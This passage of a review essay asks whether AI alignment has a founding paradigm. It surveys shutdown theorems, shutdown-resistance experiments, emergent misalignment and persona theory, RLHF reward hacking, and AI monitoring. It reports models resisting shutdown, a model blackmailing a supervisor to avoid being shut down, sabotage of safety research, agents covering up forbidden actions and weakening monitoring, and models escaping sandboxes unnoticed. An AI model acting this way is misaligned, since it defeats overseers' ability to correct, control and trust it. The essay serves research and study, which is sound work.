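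The proof is not very surprising, since the agent gets its largest reward for waiting. The more ambitious result covers agents that act over many rounds, learn their goals imperfectly and create other agents. It bounds the probability of a safety failure, but its conditions are much stricter than they look. Each safety margin has to exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one and *B* is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task score. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is less than α₄, while *B* is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9.

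An agent that values the next round less than a ninth as much as this one is too short-sighted for almost any job. Even for such an agent, the bound multiplies the learning error, measured against the safety margins, by more than 400 million over ten rounds. The difficulty arises because an agent that adds up its rewards for deference could gain by disobeying once, if that lets it stay on and defer many times later. This is Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown, in an agent whose first priority is obedience.

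*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) goes further and makes the value of respecting shutdown infinitely larger than the value of any task. No task could then outweigh obedience, but this alone wouldn't stop an agent from disobeying now to secure more obedience later.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could tell whether any other program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so an inspector could certify an agent for a limited period.

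### Asking real models to stop

Current language models weren't built to have any of these utility functions, so researchers have to test whether they stop when told to. In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model fetched the problems one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that its next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

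According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2% when it was told that this took priority over "literally any other instruction".

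Some people took the results as evidence of a drive to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that confusing instructions were the cause. When they told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to run the command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which should have alarmed a model that wanted to survive.

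This is strong evidence against a survival drive in that experiment. It is weaker evidence against the coffee argument, which doesn't assume such a drive. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing roughly what the argument predicts. But you could not have predicted from the argument or any of the theorems that a change of wording takes Grok 4 from 67% to 2%.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed one source of confusion by letting models check whether a shutdown request came from the authorised operator. They inserted six kinds of request at various points in records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, though the same model failed only 0.9%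 of the time on another.

Models did much worse without the check, with Claude Fable 5 going from 0% to 23% on one set of tasks and Qwen from 11.7% to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. This resembles the problem of the toddler and the car, since an agent that can't tell who is asking has to choose between ignoring its owner and obeying a stranger.

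Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. One model was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and told to terminate, but wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". These stated reasons may not be the real causes.

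These tests mainly cover the first item on Soares and colleagues' list, whether an agent stops when told to. Thornley's theorems are mainly about the second and third, whether it interferes with the button beforehand. An experiment Anthropic described in 2025 comes closer to testing for such interference. Claude 4 read in fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. However, a single fictional scenario is limited evidence.

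### Archimedes and the lever

Mathematics has founded sciences before. Kuhn lists statics, the study of forces in balance, among the fields that had no paradigm until one person supplied it. For statics, that person was Archimedes, who assumed, among other things, that equal weights at equal distances from a pivot balance. Six equal weights placed one unit apart along a beam therefore balance about the middle. The beam still balances if the four leftmost weights are moved to their own midpoint, one unit left of the pivot, and the other two to theirs, two units right of it. Here 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. In general, two weights balance when their distances from the pivot are in inverse proportion to their sizes.

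The physicist Ernst Mach complained that gathering the weights together assumes the result. His objection hardly mattered to anyone with a beam, because they could measure weight and distance. If the beam tipped when it should have balanced, they could look for friction at the pivot or weigh the beam itself.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, is closer to the present case because his main theorem concerned ideal codes that nobody knew how to build. He proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. For a channel of bandwidth *W*, with a signal *S* times as strong as the noise, the capacity is

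*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Modems sent 300 bits per second in the early 1960s and 28,800 by 1994. Engineers could measure *W* and *S*, so they always knew how far their modems were from the limit.

The shutdown theorems mostly lack this kind of link. Nobody can inspect a language model and determine *U* or whether its preferences are complete. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theory to training by assuming that a network is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, most networks would avoid shutdown in certain new situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake.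 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier theorems: knowing what an agent would do under most possible goals tells us little about what an actual agent will do. D'Alembert's theorem about frictionless fluids had a similar gap between the ideal case and the real one.

Thornley's behavioural definition of preference is the best link so far between proofs about ideal agents and work on trained networks. Anyone can count how often a model chooses a later shutdown, and Cullen and colleagues used the proof to decide what to train and what to measure. They can't yet predict how far the trained behaviour will carry over to a new situation, or explain why the Qwen model still paid 30% of the time.

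By Kuhn's standards the off-switch game is a good model to copy. It is small and clear, and later researchers have added irrational humans, wrong beliefs, hidden information and several rounds. Most of those extensions came from people who already worked on the theory of agents. People in other fields have taken an interest, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses Thornley's theorems in a legal argument about controlling AI agents. Experimenters are interested in shutdown too, so the problem itself may be acute in Kuhn's sense. But Thornley is a co-author of both the training experiments and *ShutdownMod*, so they are poor evidence that the theorems have won over researchers from another school. A mistake in his second theorem would remove much of the rationale for the training experiments but would not make the 63,000 shutdown tests any less useful.

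## A puzzling effect and its explanation: emergent misalignment and personas

The theorems about shutdown start from an agent whose preferences are already fixed, but in early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little training can drastically change what a real model appears to want. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers expressed a desire to harm people or take power.

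They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code instead, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the user's requests to ask for it explicitly. The second result is more puzzling, because the model learned to write essentially the same code.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score how aligned each answer was from 0 to 100.

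| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did much more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in every case. But the two Qwen models also lost 11 and 5 points after fine-tuning on secure code, so part of their decline with insecure code probably comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

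Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains, an emergently misaligned model may still refuse a harmful request, but it gives harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model on bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

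### From bad advice to cheating

Other researchers soon found the effect in much smaller models. Edward Turner and colleagues trained models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. The team could produce the effect by training only a tiny add-on to one part of the network.

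Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including law, education and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The earlier experiments had used text written by another model with instructions to be wrong, and that text might have carried traces of a bad attitude. Because a score carries far less information than text, Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

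Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but models often learn to cheat during training by exploiting flaws in the tests used to grade them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model attempted sabotage when the researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase.

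### A character learned from text

The leading explanation begins with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, many of them about people. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It therefore learns to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas. Developers then train it to answer users as one character, a helpful assistant.

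Suppose someone now fine-tunes the model on insecure code. A competent and honest assistant would rarely write such code without being asked, but a malicious or careless character might. Training strengthens the malicious character because that makes the model better at predicting the training examples. Such a character also has views about ruling the world, and these start to appear in the model's answers too.

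One way to make this precise is to treat each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. After *n* examples,

odds of a malicious character = starting odds × (*b*/*g*)ⁿ

where *b* is the probability that a malicious character would give such an answer and *g* the probability that a good assistant would. As an illustration, let the starting odds be 1 to 1,000, with *b* = 50% and *g* = 5%. Each example multiplies the odds by 10, so they are even after three examples and 10 to 1 after four. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so *b*/*g* is about 1 and the odds don't change. This accounts for Betley and colleagues' second control.

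Training must give recent examples much more weight than this formula does. After 6,000 examples, the odds in this illustration would be astronomical, and a few good answers should make no difference. Yet Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the effect with fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

### Finding the persona inside the model

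Wang and colleagues looked for the character using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most. They narrowed these to ten by adding each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracting the strongest ones from misaligned models to see whether that reduced it.

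The most powerful of the ten features responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. In their comparison, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote, while working out an answer, that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

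This was also a success for sparse autoencoders, a few months after their disappointing results in Google DeepMind's tests. Wang and colleagues say the dictionary gave them hypotheses to test sooner than simpler methods did. They admit it was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

They had found the features by examining models that were already misaligned, which leaves open whether the character was there beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts persona directions before any misaligned training, then tests their influence against that of random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give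 misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Predictions that could fail

The account based on internal features would be hard to defend if researchers suppressed the persona features in a misaligned model and the misalignment remained. It has mostly passed this test so far. But "a bad character" is too simple a description. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets produce different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that no single feature reproduces any of these mixtures. For example, the toxic persona feature makes a model recommend more crimes but doesn't make it state more falsehoods.

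Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they say the basic idea isn't new. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request that way. Training on the example should then make the assistant more like that character, whether that character's traits are harmful or harmless. In one case that fits the theory, researchers trained a model to use obsolete nineteenth-century American names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in that century, saying for instance that the United States had 38 states.

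The theory also implies that training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems should improve its behaviour. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to the pre-training text did shift the finished assistant's behaviour in the same direction. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Another testable prediction, from Marks and colleagues, is that training a model to give the first answer will make it more willing to lie about other things.

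The persona theory is less impressive when it explains results afterwards, because its proponents can choose any character from history or fiction. Woodruff reported in 2025 that training a model on certain aesthetic preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. Someone could no doubt think of a villain with those tastes, but it would have been hard to predict this effect from the theory, since so many other oddities don't have it.

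Models also make mistakes that no normal person would make. For example, a model that is good at advanced mathematics may say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a competent character but lacks the ability, like an author who gets a fact wrong. This is plausible, but astrologers also had plausible explanations for their failed predictions. The theory would be easier to test if its proponents specified in advance which failures come from the character and which from a poor portrayal.

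A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question terribly and the next one well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on each question before the bad training and could partly predict from it how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. This prediction doesn't require identifying a persona, so it supports the idea that the effect depends on what the model has already learned more than it supports the persona explanation.

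### Other explanations

Anna Soligo and colleagues explain the effect by saying that broad misalignment is an easier solution for training to find than misalignment confined to one subject, but this doesn't explain why it is easier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* complements their explanation by proposing that the persona is already in the model for training to use.

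Costa and Vicente think that bad training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had each of four models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after fine-tuning. They chose 0 or 5 for 19% of their answers before it, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Across the four models, insecure code made the answers 75% less consistent on average. Secure code reduced consistency by 60%, however, so most of that damage has little to do with bad conduct. This complicates the idea that the model simply exchanges one intact character for another.

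*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that doesn't need characters. The researchers found that poisoned training data can have little effect alone, yet produce a hidden bad behaviour once someone adds clean, contrasting data. People would normally expect clean data to dilute the poison. The paper explains the result with a simple regression, a standard statistical method for working out which of several factors goes with an outcome. The poisoned data alone leave it unclear whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to some cue that accompanies it. The clean data provide the contrast that ties the behaviour to the cue.

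They found the same pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which presumably has no personas. So at least part of what looks like a change of character may be ordinary statistical learning about when to do what. But regression explains only when the behaviour appears, while the persona account explains why a model that has learned to cheat on small tasks should also say that it wants to harm people.

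Clarke and colleagues also found a limit to inoculation prompting, the most useful application of the persona account. When developers can't remove bad behaviour from the training data, they add an instruction asking for it, as in Betley and colleagues' second control. The behaviour is then weak evidence about the model's character, much as praising a child for playing a bully in a school play doesn't teach the child to bully. This reduces misbehaviour under normal instructions. Under the instruction used in training, however, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers. The persona account can allow for this if a model may learn different characters for different contexts, but it gave no reason to expect that clean data would make things worse.

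*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. The persona account at least makes sense of this, since what an example implies about a character may differ from what it openly contains. A more demanding test would be whether persona features can identify such data in advance. There is some hope that they can, because Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature increase when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their ordinary tests found no misalignment at that level.

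### How solid is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are the most sceptical. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

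This shows that a superficial property of the data can look like a change of character. It doesn't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion, because Rao and colleagues reproduced it themselves. Wang and colleagues' quick cure used a different model and different data, so it may be sound, but it should be checked in the same way.

When Rao and colleagues compared successive versions of the trained add-on, they also found no consistent link between misbehaviour and the sudden internal changes that Turner's team had reported. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* objects that such evidence is only correlational, whereas the persona studies intervene on the model and observe the effect. The objection is fair, though it doesn't affect the finding about length. Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on the training method, as *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing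 a misalignment persona* (2026) reports for Qwen2.5 models.

An effect that is sensitive to small details may be spurious, or it may depend on a part of the apparatus that nobody has noticed, such as the hand that held Kleist's bottle. Researchers can find out which by varying one detail at a time, as Rao and colleagues did with length.

### Who builds on the explanation

Emergent misalignment is probably alignment's closest equivalent to the Leyden jar. It is surprising, and people who disagree about its cause can describe it in the same words. Outsiders can repeat it on models that anyone can download, which has allowed groups in Bonn, São Paulo and Maryland to work on it. The persona account is comparable to Franklin's theory, which explained why the jar wouldn't charge when it stood on wax. It similarly explains a strange control result, that training on insecure code didn't make models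 broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples had asked for such code.

Researchers who study the insides of networks now work on this account alongside those who study misbehaviour. Among its main proponents, Lindsey and Olah come from interpretability, while Marks had led the experiment on finding a model's hidden objective. This is a smaller change than it sounds, since the two groups already shared tools and sometimes employers. Evans, who helped discover the effect, also co-wrote *Homeopathic Learning*, so the literature is less independent than the number of papers suggests. In a sign of wider use, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an institute outside the large AI companies, refines inoculation prompting in *Don’t Inoculate Everything* and tests whether its version limits emergent misalignment.

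Engineers could adopt inoculation prompting without believing the persona theory, as astronomers adopted Copernicus's mathematics without believing that the Earth moves. They might think the model has only learned a statistical link between an instruction and a behaviour. Adding stories about admirable AI systems to the pre-training text is better evidence that they believe the theory, because they would otherwise have much less reason to expect it to work.

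Emergent misalignment also matters for scalable oversight. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that learns to cheat because its supervisors reward wrong answers may also misbehave more broadly. If so, a judge's mistakes would do more harm than teaching a few wrong answers, and accurate judging would be more valuable. None of the debate experiments measured this, but researchers could compare models trained by debate with models trained under an ordinary judge to see which show more of the toxic persona.

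### Will advanced systems still be characters?

Theorists who study ideal agents worry instead about systems like the one in the coffee-fetching argument, which could resist shutdown without being malicious or resembling a fictional character. If the danger comes from such systems, learning to suppress villainous personas won't remove it.

Marks and colleagues take this seriously and describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour its character explains. At one end, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the underlying network has alien goals of its own and is only playing the assistant, so it could stop. At the other end, the "operating system" view holds that the network only runs a simulation and any goals belong to the simulated character.

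They favour neither extreme, but they give a reason to expect characters to remain important. Training tends to reuse what a network has already learned, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A model that can already imitate people pursuing goals has little need to learn goal-seeking from scratch. A sceptic can answer that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples. Developers are also doing more reinforcement learning with language models, which may eventually produce goals that didn't come from any character.

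The evidence hasn't settled this yet. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model was completing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant. It still assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. The result could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the assistant's character now influences everything the network writes.

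Marks and colleagues say that developers greatly increased this later training during 2025 without making the persona account noticeably worse at predicting behaviour. They base this on impression rather than measurement, and they accept that the account could become much less useful in future.

They also describe a way it could fail even if there is no hidden agent behind the personas. Imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he knows nothing about them. The user would still be deceived, and an auditor who searched the model for a dishonest character wouldn't find one.

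## Whether alignment already has a founding achievement, or could have one

The persona account describes what happens when developers train a model to play an assistant. Nearly all of them do this in much the same way, by training on human feedback. One could argue that this method is alignment's founding achievement, and that people who call the field preparadigmatic have overlooked it. The argument runs:

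1. A founding achievement is a concrete piece of work that researchers copy and that leaves them problems to solve.
2. Every major AI company trains its models on human feedback or by a method descended from it, and researchers have worked on the problems it leaves for almost a decade.
3. So alignment already has a founding achievement.

This goes further than Sharkey's claim that interpretability inherited a paradigm, which concerns only one school.

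### Training on human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, so they trained the robot by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked better.

With a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts people's choices:

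P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose *A* about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original chatbot. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

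Later researchers replaced the human judges with a model that applies written principles, or found ways to do without the reward model. Others studied why the penalty is necessary. Too much training leads to reward hacking, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, with a large reward model standing in for people, and found that the true score followed a simple curve:

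true score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the chatbot, and *a* and *b* are constants for a reward model of a given size that change smoothly as the size changes. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, for example, the true score rises until *d* is about 7.4, then falls back to zero at about 20. The formula gives a quantitative prediction of a failure, and few other results in alignment come as close to what Kuhn asked of a maturing proto-science.

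*Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) calls alignment the dominant paradigm in AI safety, referring to this kind of training. But it uses "paradigm" loosely, and it discusses alignment in order to reject it.

The argument's second premise is true, but its first leaves out Kuhn's requirement that the achievement succeed on a problem the group considers acute. Training on human feedback got a language model to do what people ask, which is what many engineers mean by alignment. But the people who call the field preparadigmatic are mostly worried about systems that pursue their own goals, and they don't agree that better ratings show progress on that problem.

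Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent the method in the 2017 paper, and a year later they and Irving proposed debate, because people can't always tell which of two answers is better. You could call debate normal science within a human-feedback paradigm, since it keeps the training method and improves the judging. That description fits scalable oversight reasonably well, but not the mathematical theory of agents or most of interpretability.

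The companies that rely on this training also report that it does not eliminate serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the team that works on Claude's character, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and in the company's own work. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 says in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI reported its agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work.

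Someone who thinks the achievement exists can answer that Kuhn never required a complete solution. Franklin couldn't explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other, and perhaps these incidents are puzzles of the same sort. This is a good reply, and the incidents alone don't refute it, but the method came with little theory of where it would fail, which weakens the reply. Nobody who understood the method in 2022 had reason to expect, for example, that training on insecure code would make a model talk about ruling the world. Gao's curve covers one kind of failure, but using it requires a trustworthy score to compare with the reward model's, and nobody has such a score for work that people can't judge.

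Kornai and colleagues object instead that the method has no definable target, because people disagree about values. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* gives an example of how feedback can mislead. Users' approval shaped an update to GPT-4o, and the training worked in the sense that it produced what people rewarded. Many users rated the updated model highly, but it was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

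Kornai and colleagues would rather base safety on a system's ability to reason, which should improve as systems do. They start from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they respect other people's freedom and well-being. Two logicians have since formalised his argument in a proof checker, which confirms that the conclusion follows from his premises. But a network could follow the proof and still not act on it. Kornai and colleagues give the example of a person who knows they shouldn't eat the cheesecake but eats it anyway, and much of their paper is a research plan for dealing with such conflicts.

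### Is alignment a science at all?

Kuhn's account may not apply to alignment, because he was writing about sciences, which try to understand something, and alignment researchers are trying to make something safe. If alignment is a technology, it may not need a founding achievement, any more than bridge-building did.

People who argue this can point to Kuhn's exemption for medicine, technology and law in *The Route to Normal Science*. But the exemption covers only journals, specialist societies and places in the curriculum. Kuhn doesn't say that a technology can do without a paradigm.

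He gives the objection better support two chapters later, where he says that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. Scientists working within a paradigm make rapid progress partly because they choose problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough, but nobody can promise alignment researchers that their problems are solvable.

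Some people on the alignment forums would rather study the Apollo programme than Kuhn. One of them objected that Kuhn's theory has little support beyond his own case studies. This person also argued that alignment researchers largely agree about the goal, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and are confused about the means, whereas physicists without a paradigm could disagree about what counts as an explanation. They added that theories of AI agents will probably look more like biology than physics, so most of the work will be filling in mechanisms after researchers broadly understand what is going on. They thought Kuhn applied better to interpretability, where researchers had real networks to study before anyone had capable agents.

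The premise about agreement is doubtful. People disagree about what is "good for humanity", and *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* lists some of the options: a system could follow its user, its owner's shareholders, the majority, its developers' values or an objective morality, if there is one. These would often require different behavior. By contrast, Apollo's engineers had to land a man on the moon and bring him back, and everyone would know whether they had succeeded.

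They also had sciences to work from. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, and it follows from Newton's laws:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

The developers of a language model have no equation for how much oversight it will need, whereas engineers could calculate how much propellant a trip to the moon would take long before they built the spacecraft. The ratio of a rocket's initial mass to its final mass is e^(Δ*v*/*u*), where Δ*v* is the speed it gains and *u* is the speed at which it expels gas. To leave a low orbit for the moon, a spacecraft needs about 3.1 kilometres per second of extra speed, and the upper stage's engine expelled gas at about 4.1 kilometres per second. The ratio is then e^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, so more than half of the craft's initial mass had to be propellant.

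Yet Apollo's engineers didn't have a theory for everything. The F-1 engines on the first stage tended to develop violent pressure waves that could destroy them, and nobody could predict which designs would be stable. So the engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the design until the waves died away within a tenth of a second, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests.

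Sometimes the technology comes before the science. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not explain what limits the efficiency of such engines until 1824. Kuhn wrote that technology has often been vital to the birth of new sciences, because the crafts reveal facts that nobody would find by chance. People who train models have already found some facts of this kind, such as the ways models learn to exploit flaws in their graders.

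So engineering does not always rest on a science that somebody else has founded. People could see how well both the F-1 and the steam engine worked. Instruments on the F-1 recorded every wave, and mine owners compared steam engines by how much water each raised per bushel of coal. Trial and error works well when failures are visible and survivable. But a model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test, and people who fear an AI takeover think the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

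Parts of alignment clearly suit the engineering approach, including the proxy tasks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The approach is sound where a good measure exists, but otherwise someone first has to find out what to measure. Researchers studying electricity needed the work of Franklin and his successors before they could do that.

### An object that keeps changing

Doctors can test a drug on the disease it is meant to cure, but alignment researchers are supposed to ensure the safety of systems that nobody has built yet, and the systems they can test change every few months. If a founding achievement has to be a result that visibly works, and nobody can see whether a result works on a future system, alignment can't have one.

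*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a related argument, comparing alignment to bringing up children, staying married or keeping peace between countries. People have to maintain these conditions, and no one expects a paper to solve them. One commenter replied that a system good enough at managing and negotiating could reasonably count as a solution, since it would do the maintaining. That may be right, but it assumes that the system is trustworthy, which is what is in question.

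Monitoring is a good test of how far this objection goes, because many developers share the method. One language model reads another's actions or written reasoning and flags anything wrong. A system is "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch its misbehavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

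In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, used interviews with 25 experts to forecast how AI systems would become harder to oversee. Seven months later Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that they had since tested new models before release and found many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and gives this as the reason oversight matters so much.

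凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't detect this kind of thinking. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

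In another test, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

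Monitoring is a shared method that is becoming less effective because models are becoming more capable. If someone had declared it the foundation of alignment in 2025, that claim would now be hard to defend. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A newer model is not necessarily harder to make safe in every respect. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times longer. The testers still got past every system, and safeguards against users are only part of the problem.

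A field can also have a foundation when the thing it studies keeps changing. Influenza viruses change so quickly that the World Health Organization recommends strains for new vaccines twice a year. No vaccine solves influenza, but virologists agree about what the virus is, how it mutates and why last year's vaccine may fail, so they can study the change itself.

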